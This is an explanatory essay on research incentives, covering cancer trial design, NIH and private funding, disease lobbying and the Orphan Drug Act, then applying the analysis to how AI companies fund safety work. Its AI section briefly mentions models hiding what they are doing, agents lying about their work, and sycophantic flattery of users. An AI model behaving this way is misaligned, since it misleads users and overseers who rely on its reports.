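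Blood cancers had about 112 percent more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, and their number of trials didn't fall as survival rose. If blood cancers were simply easier to study, they should have had more trials at every level of survival. But among the deadliest cancers, where a surrogate endpoint saves little time, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials. Blood cancers had more trials only among patients who could expect to live longer, where surrogate endpoints save the most time. Blood cancers could still be easier to study only in patients with good survival, but that would be a strange coincidence.

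Shorter trials therefore seem to attract more research. But a social planner would also prefer quick projects, because they bring drugs to patients sooner, so this alone doesn't show that companies do too little long-term research. The researchers therefore compared companies with public funders. When five-year survival was ten percentage points higher, there were 8.6 percent fewer publicly funded trials, and private trials fell by a further 4.4 percent. Of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a recorded funder, nearly all were publicly funded.

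This comparison is informative, but public funders don't necessarily choose the trials that would most benefit society. They may support long trials because companies avoid them, which would make companies' bias against long trials look larger than it is. They may also spend much of their money testing new uses for drugs that companies have already developed, which would make public and private trials look too similar. The funder's identity was also missing for about half of the trials.

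All six approved prevention drugs fit the same explanation, because each relied on either a surrogate endpoint or a publicly funded trial. Tamoxifen was already on sale as a breast cancer treatment when a publicly funded trial showed it could prevent the disease in women at high risk. The companies that made vaccines against cervical cancer used infection with HPV, which causes the cancer, as a surrogate endpoint, so they didn't have to wait for cancers to develop.

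### The value of a quicker measurement

Budish and colleagues estimated that if trials for all cancers had been as quick as those for blood cancers, Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 would have gained about 890,000 years of life, worth $89 billion if each year is valued at $100,000. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of $7 billion to $172 billion. It also includes the benefit of getting drugs to patients sooner, which society would enjoy even if companies had no bias against long projects. It is therefore a rough measure of the value of faster trials, not of the harm the bias does.

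A surrogate endpoint helps only if it predicts what happens to patients. Men with more advanced prostate cancer tend to have higher blood levels of a protein called PSA, but the protein doesn't drive the disease, so a drug that lowers it may not help them live longer. Finding a reliable surrogate can take decades. The Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded, identified high blood pressure and cholesterol as major risks for heart disease. Companies later won approval for many heart drugs by showing that they lowered one or the other. A single company would have had little reason to pay for the study, because its competitors could have used the results for free.

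### Delay is a different problem from diffuse benefits

A man with early prostate cancer knows he is ill, has a great deal to gain from treatment, and can pay for it as easily as a man with advanced cancer, so his benefit is just as concentrated. If companies neglect him because the trial would outlast the patent, the cause is delay, which reduces the share of the benefit they can capture even when the benefit is concentrated.

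So there are two possible reasons why prevention research attracts so little money. Kremer and Snyder argued that vaccines earn less than drugs because the seller can't tell high-risk buyers from low-risk ones. A company testing a preventive also has to wait for healthy people to fall ill, which may take so long that the patent is nearly worthless. Either problem could keep a product off the market, and it's hard to tell which one did by counting finished vaccines. The HPV vaccine, for example, had both a quick surrogate endpoint and many people at risk.

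The two problems need different solutions. A quicker measurement would help a company that could sell a cancer preventive but would have to wait 20 years to prove that it works. It wouldn't help when there is nothing to sell, as in Budish and colleagues' example of a trial of whether a particular pattern of exercise prevents heart disease.

### Does public money go where private money doesn't?

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, doesn't need to recover its costs from patients. Its budget was $47.7 billion in 2023, about half of the $96 billion that American drug companies spent on research and development. *Healthcare Innovation Across the Racial Divide* (Cabral, Gardenghi and colleagues, 2025) compares how the NIH and the companies divided their efforts among 96 diseases from 2000 to 2019.

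Companies don't publish their research spending on each disease, so the researchers counted company-sponsored clinical trials instead. They measured NIH's research by its grant money. They measured the harm from each disease by the number of deaths, its scientific promise by the number of published papers, and its potential revenue by what patients and insurers spent on treating it. They estimated how research responded two years later to each of these factors, holding the others constant.

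Both the NIH and private funders responded to deaths. A disease that caused 1 percent more deaths received about 0.25 percent more NIH money and had about 0.16 percent more private trials. A disease with 1 percent more spending on treatment had 0.14 percent more private trials. It also received 0.10 percent more NIH money, but that difference could have been due to chance.

Cabral and colleagues conclude that companies pursue revenue and NIH largely does not. The evidence for a contrast is weaker than that suggests, because the two estimates, 0.14 and 0.10, are close together and both are very uncertain. The contrast was clearer in data from 2008 onwards, with estimates of 0.18 for companies and 0.04 for NIH. By then NIH had begun classifying its own grants by disease, so the researchers no longer had to rely on a machine-learning program to do it.

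The study focuses mainly on diseases that weigh more heavily on Black Americans. For each disease, the researchers divided its share of all deaths among Black Americans by its share of all deaths among White Americans. Diseases with a ratio one unit higher, roughly the difference between an ordinary disease and one that falls unusually heavily on Black patients, had about 20 percent fewer private trials and 21 percent more NIH money. These figures are adjusted for deaths, published papers and spending on treatment.

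The researchers then calculated how research would be divided if the racial balance of deaths made no difference. Companies would run 12.3 percent more trials on the diseases that disproportionately affect Black Americans, and NIH would spend 17.9 percent less on them. The researchers valued each missing private trial at the average cost of a trial and found that the extra NIH money offset only about 10 percent of the private shortfall for these diseases. This estimate does not cover how far NIH offsets companies' neglect of other diseases.

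The researchers got a higher figure than 10 percent when they counted trials instead of dollars. NIH research often gives companies something to build on, so a relatively small grant can lead to an expensive private trial. Allowing for this, they predicted that the extra NIH money would lead to enough new trials to replace about 80 percent of the missing ones. It would replace nearly all of them for HIV and schizophrenia but less than half for hepatitis A. This estimate depends on how strongly companies respond to NIH research, which is hard to measure.

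Both figures leave out a lot of public money. The main analysis includes only grants that NIH solicited on particular topics, not grants for projects that scientists proposed themselves. It also leaves out diseases that kill 40 or fewer Americans a year. Counting deaths gives little weight to diseases that disable people without killing them. Grants can also produce research outside their official subject. *Cross-disease spillover from research funding*, a 2024 study of the world's largest medical research funders, found that money aimed at one disease often produced papers about others.

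It is also unclear why companies run fewer trials on these diseases. Potential revenue, as the researchers measured it, doesn't seem to explain the shortfall. They also argue that difficulty recruiting Black patients isn't the cause, because publicly funded trials showed no statistically significant shortfall. But the estimate was about 14 percent fewer public trials, not far from the 20 percent for private ones, so recruitment may still be part of the reason. The shortfall is troubling whatever its cause, but it isn't clear evidence that companies favour concentrated benefits, because sickle cell disease, one of the conditions that falls most heavily on Black Americans, affects relatively few people and does each of them great harm.

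### How patient groups influence public money

Public money can also follow concentrated benefits, because patients with a lot at stake can organise to ask for it. Hegde and Sampat studied lobbying and NIH grants for 955 rare diseases from 1998 to 2008 in *Can private money buy public science?* They found about 50 organisations with an interest in research on at least one of the diseases that had spent at least $10,000 on lobbying within six months. These ranged from the American Cancer Society to groups for single conditions, such as the International Rett Syndrome Association.

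These groups lobby Congress, which sets NIH's budget. Committee reports on spending bills may urge NIH to support research on a particular disease. These requests are called soft earmarks because they don't set aside any money. Diseases whose advocates spent more on lobbying received more soft earmarks the following year, from both the House and the Senate.

NIH then appears to respond by inviting scientists to apply for grants on the disease. Each soft earmark was associated with roughly 18 percent more money in solicited grants the following year, but had no clear effect on grants for projects that scientists proposed themselves. After Hegde and Sampat accounted for earmarks, lobbying had no separate association with NIH money, which supports the idea that lobbying influences NIH through Congress.

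The total effect is modest. Lobbying and earmarks account for about 3 to 15 percent of NIH's new spending on rare diseases, according to *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding*, a summary from NYU Stern, Hegde's business school. Solicited grants make up less than a third of all NIH grants, so this kind of lobbying can't influence most of the agency's money.

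Even a small share of a large budget can be a good return on lobbying. *The Disease Lobbies* (The Dish, 2013) reports that the sociologist Rachel Best followed 53 diseases over 19 years and found that every $1,000 spent on lobbying was associated with $25,000 more in research support the following year. She could not separate cause from effect, since a disease that is attracting scientific and public attention may gain both lobbyists and grants. She also found signs that diseases people blame on the patient's own behaviour, such as liver cancer, may have lost out on funding when advocates presented other patients as helpless victims.

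Lobbying doesn't necessarily make the allocation of research money worse. Groups lobbied more as deaths from their disease rose, and their lobbying was more likely to be accompanied by a change in funding when scientists had recently made progress on the disease. Hegde and Sampat suggest that lobbyists may be giving Congress useful information. That defence is weaker for research that helps many kinds of patient a little, because such research is unlikely to have an active patient group.

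### Following profit is not the same as ignoring social value

A larger elderly population brings in more revenue for heart drugs, but it also increases the number of people a new heart drug would help, so a social planner would have increased heart research too. The results of Acemoglu and Linn, and of Dubois and colleagues, therefore show that companies respond to profit, but not that they respond too much. Dubois and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about welfare from the number of new drugs. The first effective drug for a disease may do far more good than the fifth, and because insurers or governments usually pay, sales don't measure what a drug is worth to the patient.

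Showing that research money is misdirected requires comparing cases where research is equally valuable but companies can collect different amounts. Cabral and colleagues come fairly close to this comparison. Their estimates imply that if two diseases cause the same number of deaths and have the same number of published papers, but patients and insurers spend twice as much on one, that disease will have about 10 percent more private trials. Even this difference might be justified, because the extra spending may reflect suffering that a count of deaths leaves out, as with a painful disease that rarely kills but can be expensive to treat.

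The cancer study offers the best evidence of a real distortion, because companies turned away from long trials more sharply than public funders did. The fall in public trials was about two-thirds as large as the fall in private ones. But this distortion favours quick results, and it would exist even if every benefit went to a small group of paying patients.

None of these studies directly tests whether companies neglect diffuse benefits, and their methods probably miss the clearest examples. The studies count new drugs, or trials that companies chose to sponsor. Research on exercise, diet or a cheap old drug may never lead to a new product, so if nobody funds it, these counts don't show the gap.

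## What do drugs for rare diseases show?

A large benefit to each person isn't enough to attract research. Before 1983, drug companies mostly weren't eager to help people with rare diseases. According to *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?* (Yin, 2006), a congressional survey found that only ten drugs for rare diseases had reached the American market in the previous decade, and that the FDA had only ever approved 36. Some companies left promising drugs, known as orphan drugs, undeveloped because they couldn't patent them or expected the trials to cost more than sales would bring in.

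The main obstacle was that developing a drug costs about as much for a few thousand patients as for a few million. *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019) points out that it may even cost more for the smaller group, because researchers can struggle to find enough patients for a trial.

### How the number of patients sets the price

Suppose a drug costs $900 million to develop and the company has ten years to earn that back before cheap copies arrive. Leaving out interest and manufacturing, it has to collect $90 million a year. That is $30 per patient if there are 3 million patients, $9,000 if there are 10,000, and $180,000 if there are 500.

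Few families could pay the higher prices themselves. But if 180 million people share the cost through their insurance premiums and taxes, each pays 50 cents a year for the drug that treats 10,000 patients. Hardly anyone will campaign against a 50-cent charge, while the patients and the company have strong reasons to campaign for it. A small group can therefore support an expensive drug as long as a much larger group pays.

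### What the Orphan Drug Act offers

Congress passed the Orphan Drug Act in January 1983, after patient groups and doctors lobbied hard for it. The Act gives a company seven years of exclusivity after the FDA approves its drug, during which the FDA won't let a competitor sell the same drug for the same rare disease. The seven years run alongside any patent, so they matter most when the patent is weak or close to expiry. The Act also created a tax credit for half the cost of clinical trials, which Congress cut to a quarter in 2017. Economists call the credit a push incentive, because it lowers the cost of research, and exclusivity a pull incentive, because it raises the reward for success.

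Yin estimates that human trials make up about two-thirds of the cost of developing a drug. In the example, they would cost $600 million, so the original credit would save the company $300 million and the current one $150 million. The table gives the yearly price per patient at which the company would break even.

| Patients | No credit | 25% credit | 50% credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | $600 | $500 | $400 |
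| 10,000 | $9,000 | $7,500 | $6,000 |
| 500 | $180,000 | $150,000 | $120,000 |

At first the Act covered any disease so uncommon that a company could not reasonably expect American sales to repay the cost of developing a drug for it. This test was right in principle, because it directed money to drugs that nobody would otherwise develop. But *Innovation and the Orphan Drug Act, 1983-2009* (Kesselheim, 2010) explains that the test was hard to apply and that companies didn't want to show the government their financial projections. In 1984 Congress replaced the test by defining a rare disease as one that affects fewer than 200,000 Americans.

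Bagley and colleagues quote a government inspector's report that called this number "an arbitrary ceiling based on the estimated prevalence of narcolepsy and multiple sclerosis". The number of Americans with multiple sclerosis later rose above that ceiling. Yin gives an estimate of 350,000 patients and says the FDA last granted orphan status to a drug for the disease in 1991.

### What happened after 1983

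Annual approvals of orphan drugs rose about thirteenfold after the Act. The FDA approved 274 between 2006 and 2015, or about 27 a year, while Kesselheim counts 34 drugs approved from 1967 to 1983 that would have qualified under the Act, or about two a year. Bagley and colleagues and many others instead compare the 274 with ten in the decade before the Act. This exaggerates the change, because the ten were only those that companies had developed without government support, according to *Rare Diseases Drug Development and AIDS* (Arno, Bonuck and Davis, 1995).

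Orphan drugs also make up a growing share of new drugs. They accounted for 23 of the 46 novel drugs that the FDA's main drug centre approved in 2025, according to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026). Part of the earlier growth in their share came from a fall in approvals of other drugs. Kesselheim summarises a study by Coté and colleagues in which orphan drugs rose from 17 percent of approvals in the mid-1980s to 31 percent in 2004–2008, while the yearly number of new orphan drugs stayed roughly constant.

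Spending has also shifted toward orphan drugs. Bagley and colleagues found that in the claims records of one large American health insurer, orphan drugs accounted for 7.3 percent of spending on brand-name drugs from 1995 to 2005 and 20.6 percent from 2006 to 2016. The records leave out Medicare's drug plans, manufacturers' rebates and most drugs that patients receive in hospital, so the national shares may differ.

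### Did trials rise because of the Act?

Drug research was growing in the 1980s anyway, so Yin compared diseases that qualified for the Act with diseases that narrowly failed to qualify. He used a patient organisation's list of 1,177 uncommon diseases, drawn up around the time the Act passed. Of these, 1,023 stayed below 200,000 patients, 148 stayed above, and six crossed that threshold during the study. He then counted the new clinical trials for each disease from 1981 to 1994.

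The number of new trials for the rare diseases rose from 16 in 1983 to 38 in 1984, while the number for the more common ones fell from 24 to 22. Yin estimates that the Act increased new trials for rare diseases by 68 percent over the whole period after 1983. The six diseases that crossed the line provide a check, because they lost the Act's benefits in different years. New trials for them fell by about 30 percent afterward.

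The effect lasted better for the more common of the rare diseases. Among diseases with fewer than 100,000 patients, new trials roughly doubled in the first three years and then dropped back. Yin's explanation is that companies tested drugs they already had and then had few others to test. Among diseases with 100,000 to 200,000 patients, the initial rise was larger and most of it lasted. Yin suggests in the published version of the work, *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (2008), that the tax credit does less in the smallest markets because it cuts a company's costs without adding to its revenue. In the example above, a company with 500 patients still needs $120,000 a year from each of them after the government has paid half the cost of the trials.

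That explanation makes sense, but the evidence for a lasting difference is weak. Only nine diseases in the 2006 version had between 100,000 and 200,000 patients, and the gap between them and the rarer diseases could have been due to chance. Yin also had only three years of data from before the Act took effect. The evidence for an overall rise in trials is stronger, since two different comparisons support it.

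### Did patients benefit?

Lichtenberg and Waldfogel (2009), in *Does Misery Love Company?*, asked whether people are better off when more people share their disease. They combined surveys of American doctors with death certificates for 479 categories of illness. In 1980–81, doctors prescribed a drug in about 45 percent of visits for relatively uncommon conditions, compared with 62 percent for relatively common ones. In 1979, 21 percent of deaths from uncommon conditions occurred before the age of 55, compared with 13 percent for common ones.

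Both gaps narrowed after the Act. By 1998 the shares of early deaths were 16 and 11 percent. The prescription figures in 1997–98 were 45 and 59 percent, and that gap narrowed only because the figure for common conditions fell.

A comparison based on the use of orphan drugs is more convincing. Prescribing rose more and early deaths fell more for conditions where doctors prescribed more orphan drugs, even after adjusting for how common each condition was. But for a condition with average use of these drugs, the extra fall was only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, out of an overall fall of 6.7 points. The Act seems to have helped patients, but most of the improvement over those two decades had other causes.

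### Higher prices and smaller trials

Several other changes made rare diseases more attractive to companies, and the biggest was probably price. By 2015 the median orphan drug in the United States cost nearly $100,000 a year, almost 20 times the median for other drugs. Bagley and colleagues give the example of Kalydeco, a drug for a mutation found in only 4 or 5 percent of people with cystic fibrosis, which itself affects about 30,000 Americans. Vertex, the drug's maker, reported $700 million in revenue from it in 2016.

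For the drug that costs $900 million, the company needs 9,000 patients to break even if insurers will pay $10,000 a year per patient, or 6,000 with the original tax credit. If insurers will pay $100,000, it needs only 900 patients, even without the credit. A tenfold rise in price therefore does far more than the credit did to make small markets viable. The Act is partly responsible for the high prices, since exclusivity keeps competitors away, but patents would have had much of the same effect.

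Insurers pay these prices partly because refusing is hard. There is often no other treatment, the patients are sympathetic and well organised, and a drug for a few thousand people barely affects an insurer's total costs. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 also stopped insurers from capping lifetime spending on a patient. Small companies with a single drug have another reason to charge a lot, because they have no other products for a government to regulate in retaliation.

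Bagley and colleagues say that manufacturers can sometimes charge more than a drug is worth. This bears on whether concentrated benefits attract too much research. A company that sells to people spending their own money can't collect more than the total benefit, but one that sells to an insurer who can't refuse may. Suppose a drug costs $800 million to develop and its health benefits to patients are worth $600 million, but insurers pay $900 million for it. The company makes $100 million, while society loses $200 million. Sweden, by contrast, has declined to pay for about half of newly approved orphan drugs.

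Development has also become cheaper for some rare diseases. Researchers increasingly use biomarkers, such as a gene mutation or a protein level, to pick out the patients whom a drug is most likely to help. Trials of orphan drugs enrol about a third as many patients as other trials, on average. Before 2003, when scientists finished mapping the human genome, the FDA granted orphan status fewer than 100 times a year. In 2017 it did so 476 times. (A company gets this status before its drug wins approval, and many such drugs never do.)

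### Turning a common disease into several rare ones

A biomarker can also split one common disease into several rare ones. Lung cancer is common, but the FDA's list of orphan drugs for 2025 includes two for lung cancers with particular mutations. If such a drug works only in those patients, its market really is small. But a company with a drug that would help everyone with a common disease could test it on a narrow group to qualify for the Act, then sell it to the rest. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, although the company can't freely advertise it for those uses.

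Yin calls this second practice balkanization. By June 2003, about 40 percent of orphan designations were for subdivisions of diseases or for other conditions missing from the original list. To find out how many were artificial, he looked for signs that companies were responding to the 200,000 limit. A company gains nothing by subdividing a disease that is already rare. It gains most when the whole disease is slightly above the limit, because for a very common disease the advertising restrictions cost more than the tax credit is worth.

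The trials broadly followed this pattern. The share of trials that were for subdivisions rose as diseases passed 200,000 patients and fell beyond about 500,000. When the six diseases on Yin's list passed the limit, trials for their qualifying subdivisions nearly quadrupled, while trials for the diseases as a whole declined. Doctors also prescribed drugs approved for subdivisions of common diseases much more often than the size of those subdivisions would suggest.

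He estimates that at least a quarter of the trials that the Act generated were for artificial subdivisions. About 10 percent were trials that companies would have run anyway under a different label. The other 15 percent were new, but for drugs whose real markets were too large to justify the subsidy. The practice clearly existed, but its share of the total is uncertain, because these figures depend on a handful of diseases near the limit and a simpler comparison of subdivisions of common and rare diseases gave no statistically significant result.

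Companies can also seek orphan status for a drug they already sell. By the end of 2017, 14 percent of orphan drugs had first won approval for a common disease. Bagley and colleagues used an insurer's records to study one of these, the arthritis drug Humira. Its orphan approvals for a form of childhood arthritis and for Crohn's disease in children made little difference to spending on those patients, probably because doctors were already prescribing it to them. After Humira was approved for hidradenitis suppurativa, a painful skin disease, those patients' share of its sales rose from about 1 percent to 3.5 percent within a year. The orphan incentive therefore rewarded paperwork for the two childhood diseases and possibly useful evidence for the skin disease.

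### How much of the reward is a windfall?

Bagley and colleagues argue that much of the Orphan Drug Act's benefit is now a windfall, meaning that it pays companies for research they would have done without it. American companies claimed an estimated $2.3 billion in orphan drug tax credits in 2017, some of it for drugs that high prices would have made profitable anyway.

Exclusivity also adds less protection than it once did. It outlasted the patents on half of the orphan drugs approved from 1985 to 1994, but on only 18 percent of those approved from 2005 to 2014. Even without legal protection, many orphan drugs have no competitors, because the market is too small for a second manufacturer. Of the orphan drugs that had been on sale long enough to face generic competition, only 27 percent did, compared with 50 percent of other drugs.

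Early sales figures suggest that windfalls were less common at first. In a study by Asbury that Kesselheim summarises, 25 of the first 40 or so orphan drugs each sold less than $1 million a year, and only three sold more than $100 million. One early bestseller, a human growth hormone from the biotechnology company Genentech, brought in $157 million in the United States in 1990, according to KEI's *Excerpts from "Comments on the Orphan Drug Act"*. By 2014 at least eight orphan drugs had worldwide sales of over $1 billion.

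Defenders of the Act can reply that it has produced new kinds of medicine. Bagley and colleagues themselves report that half of all American orphan drugs are the first in their class, meaning they work in a way no earlier drug did, and that the rate is much lower for other drugs. The difference was small in 2025, when 11 of the 23 novel orphan drugs were first in their class, compared with 9 of the 23 other novel drugs. But the orphan drugs that year included the first treatment for Barth syndrome, a life-threatening disease of the heart and muscles.

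Novelty is a good answer to the charge that companies only relabel old drugs, but it doesn't show that the companies needed the incentive, since a new kind of drug may also be very profitable, as Kalydeco was. Bagley and colleagues accept that companies would develop fewer orphan drugs without the Act, but don't estimate how many fewer. Their evidence shows that the case for the Act has weakened, but it doesn't show that most of the money is wasted.

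Part of the trouble is that the Act offers the same terms to every rare disease, although a drug for 190,000 patients may not need the help and a drug for 200 may need much more. Bagley and colleagues propose returning to a test of commercial viability and taking back the tax credit if sales exceed the company's forecast. Japan already makes companies repay research subsidies on orphan drugs that sell more than 100 million yen a year.

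### Who gained from the 2025 Medicare exemption?

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people, pays for many orphan drugs. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 required Medicare to negotiate the prices of some expensive drugs once they had been on sale for 7 years, or 11 years for biological drugs. The law exempted drugs with orphan status for a single rare disease. In July 2025 Congress extended the exemption to drugs for several rare diseases, as KFF's *People with Medicare Will Face Higher Costs for Some Orphan Drugs* (2025) explains. Congress also changed the rules for drugs that start out as orphans, so that the 7 or 11 years begin only when the FDA approves the drug for a more common disease.

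The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, expects the change to add $8.8 billion to Medicare spending over ten years, or about $2.60 a year for each American. The cost could reach $10.9 billion, depending on how Medicare treats different versions of the same drug, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Expanded price negotiation exemption for orphan drugs to cost Medicare $8.8B*.

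The gains are much more concentrated. Merck's cancer drug Keytruda won its first approval in 2014, as an orphan drug for melanoma. Its first approval for a more common disease, a type of lung cancer, came 13 months later. Those 13 months no longer count toward the wait before Medicare can negotiate the drug's price, so Medicare has to wait another year. Medicare and its patients spent $5.6 billion on Keytruda in 2023. If negotiation cut the price by 22 percent, the average in the first round, a year's delay would be worth about $1.2 billion to Merck.

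Drug companies and rare-disease groups both lobbied for the wider exemption, as Olson's theory would predict. But some of the cost is also concentrated. KFF calculates that the same 22 percent cut would reduce Keytruda patients' share of the bill by around $3,300 a year, though most have extra insurance that helps pay it. About 70,000 people in Medicare used the drug in 2023, and their reason to lobby was as strong as that of many rare-disease groups.

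Supporters argue that the 2022 law discouraged useful research. A company whose drug treated one rare disease would lose its exemption by developing the drug for a second, so it had a reason not to. The agency that runs Medicare says the wider exemption will encourage companies to develop treatments for rare conditions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Upcoming CMS drug negotiations to cost US $8.8B*.

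This is a reasonable argument for exempting drugs that treat several rare diseases and nothing else. It is much weaker for Keytruda, because a longer wait in the 2020s can't encourage research that Merck finished in 2014. The longer wait might encourage other companies to start with a rare disease, but nobody yet knows how many will. Medicare set prices for 13 more drugs in November 2026 (Gardner, 2026, *Medicare sets 2028 prices for 13 new drugs under Biden-era law*). That was the first round under the new rules, so it is too early to look for an effect on research.

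### What a small group needs to attract research

Rare-disease patients had a great deal to gain from new drugs before 1983, but companies neglected them. Their situation improved when three other conditions were also met. Insurers and governments were willing to pay high prices for their drugs, patents or the Orphan Drug Act kept competitors from selling the same drug, and patient groups were organised well enough to get the Act passed. Organisation also helped some of these groups win research money from the NIH later, and it made it harder for insurers to refuse to pay.

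Of those who benefit from AI safety work, business customers come closest to this position. A bank whose clients use a chatbot could lose a lot from a serious mistake, has money to spend on preventing one, and can switch to another developer. The developer can also refuse to serve anyone who doesn't pay.

Victims of AI-generated sexual images may have as much at stake as many patients, but they are hard to organise, and no insurer pays for prevention for them the way a health plan pays for drugs. Businesses that rely on published safety tests have money and could form a group to pay for testing, but they would not have exclusive use of the results.

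The public is in the weakest position of all. A single piece of shared safety research lowers each person's risk only slightly, the public has no insurer to pay on its behalf, and a group that large is hard to organise.

A government could create exclusivity for safety research, as Congress did for orphan drugs. Insured patients can usually still get a drug that only one company has the right to sell. But if one AI developer had the sole right to a safety method for seven years, its competitors might go without it, and the public would be exposed to the risk from their systems.

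## Which AI safety work do AI companies have reason to fund?

AI companies pay for a lot of safety work, but people disagree about how much of it the companies would fund without pressure from governments or their own staff. Some argue that safety is a public good, so companies will spend far less on it than it is worth to society. Others argue that much of the work on alignment (getting a model to do what its developer and users intend) pays for itself, because customers want models that follow instructions and don't embarrass them.

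### The argument that safety is a public good

Suppose a developer spends $50 million on a method for detecting when a model is hiding what it is doing, and the method would be worth $2 billion to the world if every developer used it. If the developer publishes the method, its competitors can use it for free. If it keeps the method secret, their models stay as dangerous as before and most of the benefit is lost. Either way, the developer can't charge the people it could make safer. This is Arrow's argument about research in general, applied to a case where most of the beneficiaries aren't customers.

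A developer's potential losses are also limited. If a company worth $500 billion released a model that did $5 trillion of damage, its owners would lose at most $500 billion, even if a court took everything the company had. They would have no financial reason to care about the other $4.5 trillion of harm.

Competition makes caution more expensive, because a developer that spends three months on extra tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI allowed for this in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on the most serious risks from its models. Under one clause, the company "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to the clause.

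The public-good argument is weaker when an accident would hurt the whole industry. If one developer's mistake led governments to restrict every developer, the few largest companies would each lose heavily. In Olson's terms, they are a small enough group to organise, and one very large developer might pay for the necessary research alone. But they would be paying to protect their own businesses, so they would have little reason to continue once those were safe.

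### The argument that customers pay for alignment

Tsoy gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot gives unqualified legal advice to a customer who asks about cancelling a booking. This hurts the agency's reputation, so the agency will pay more for a model that is less likely to do it. The developer then has a commercial reason to do the safety work, even if neither company cares about the public.

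Delaney and colleagues report that two training methods are reasonably effective at stopping chatbots from being offensive or insensitive. One uses people's ratings of a model's answers, and the other uses ratings by an AI model that follows written principles. Both make embarrassing incidents less likely. A good reputation for safety probably also helps a company hire talented staff.

Companies may have more commercial reason to fund alignment work as models become more capable. Someone who asks a chatbot a question can read the answer before acting on it. A business that leaves an AI agent to work on its software overnight can't check every step, so it has more to lose if the agent misunderstands its instructions or lies about what it did. On this view, the main technical problem in alignment is also one of the industry's main commercial problems, and spending on it should rise with sales.

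But customers pay only to prevent failures that they notice and that hurt them. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack would prefer a model with fewer safeguards, and the people a refusal protects may never have dealt with the developer. Users who enjoy flattery also won't pay to remove sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* lists sycophancy among the dangerous side effects that alignment research has overlooked.

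A company's reasons to fund safety research also depend on when the research will benefit it. Research on human feedback includes some work that benefits companies now and some that may do so only much later. As models improve, people will find it harder to judge their answers, which limits how well human ratings can train them. One proposed solution is debate, in which two copies of a model criticise each other's arguments and a person picks the winner. Delaney and colleagues judged in 2024 that debate was too early in its development to help the products then on sale, so it did less for a company's reputation than the methods that already worked.

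### A model of one developer and many deployers

Tsoy's model shows how far customers' demand for safety reaches a developer that sells through other companies. It has one developer and several deployers that compete with one another, and they make their decisions in this order:

1. The developer decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. The developer negotiates an access fee with each deployer separately.
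3. Each deployer decides whether to add safety training of its own.
4. The deployers decide how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

Only the deployers face damaged reputations or fines when accidents happen. The developer cares about safety because a deployer that expects fewer accidents will pay more for access.

The developer's training helps every deployer, but it suits each of them less well than training on the deployer's own data. If the developer's safety level is *n*, it is worth *n*^ρ to each deployer, where ρ measures how well the training transfers and lies between zero and one. When ρ is 0.5, 25 units from the developer do as much for a deployer as five units of its own. (One of the developer's units represents the safety that the model has before any extra training.)

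Suppose there are ten deployers, a unit of training costs everyone the same, and ρ is 0.5. The developer charges a subscription and has a bargaining power of 0.5, so it gets half of what each deployer gains from the deal. The deployers also do some safety training themselves, so any extra training by the developer saves them money.

When the developer's level is *n*, one more unit saves each deployer about 0.5/√*n* units, so it saves all ten of them 5/√*n*. The developer collects half of that, 2.5/√*n*, through higher fees. It keeps buying units until this amount falls to the cost of one unit, which happens when √*n* is 2.5 and *n* is 6.25. The industry as a whole would benefit from more units until the full saving fell to the cost of one unit, when √*n* is 5 and *n* is 25.

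With equal unit costs, the general formulas are:

developer's choice = (*m* × φ × ρ)^(1/(1 − ρ))

best for the industry = (*m* × ρ)^(1/(1 − ρ))

Here *m* is the number of deployers and φ is the developer's bargaining power. In the example, the developer captures half of the benefit but chooses only a quarter of the best level. If its bargaining power were 0.8, it would choose 16 units. Doubling the number of deployers instead would raise its choice to 25 units, but the best level would rise to 100.

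All ten deployers could gain by jointly paying the developer to do more. But they negotiate separately, and only after the developer has spent its money, so none has a reason to pay the full value of what it receives. This is the hold-up problem that vaccine companies face in Kremer and Snyder's work.

### How deployers fill the gap

The final products can still be as safe if the developer does too little. For example, if each deployer wants a safety level of 12 and buys whatever the developer hasn't supplied, every product still reaches 12.

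| | Developer's own choice | Best for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety level | 6.25 | 25 |
| Value to each deployer | 2.5 | 5 |
| Units each deployer adds | 9.5 | 7 |
| Final safety level | 12 | 12 |
| Total units paid for | 100.25 | 94 |

The products are equally safe in both cases, but the companies together spend 6.25 more units when the developer does less, because ten deployers each repeat work that the developer could have done once. If the developer raised its level to 25, it would spend another 18.75 units and save the deployers 25. It would collect only half of that saving, 12.5 units, so it would lose money.

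This result holds only if the deployers want a safety level above 5, so that they would still do some training even if the developer chose the best level for the industry. If training were so expensive for the deployers that they left it all to the developer, the developer's low spending could make the products less safe.

Competition can also lead deployers to spend more on safety than is best for the industry as a whole. A deployer that has fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take sales from its rivals. It counts those sales as a gain, but the industry gains nothing from them because the rivals lose them. The same thing happens when several companies race for one discovery.

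The size of this effect depends on how similar the deployers' products are and how quickly accidents fall with more training. Suppose the products are halfway between unrelated and interchangeable, and doubling the safety level halves the avoidable cost of accidents. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the safety level of 12 that the deployers choose is twice the level that would maximise the industry's profit.

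| What is counted | Best safety level |
|---|---|
| Profits of the developer and deployers | 6 |
| Those profits, plus customers' gains from using the products | 11.6 |
| The same, minus customers' uncompensated losses from accidents | 15.9 |

The deployers therefore spend far too much if only the companies' profits count, but about the right amount if customers' gains from cheaper and more plentiful products count too. Tsoy's main analysis leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers. An appendix adds it, and the last row of the table uses that version. It assumes that accidents harm customers as much as they harm deployers, and that enough training could prevent all of this harm. Under those assumptions, deployers spend too little.

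Harm to customers doesn't always make it best to spend more on safety training. The training makes products cheaper to run, so people use them more. If it can't prevent most of the harm, the extra use may do more damage than the training prevents.

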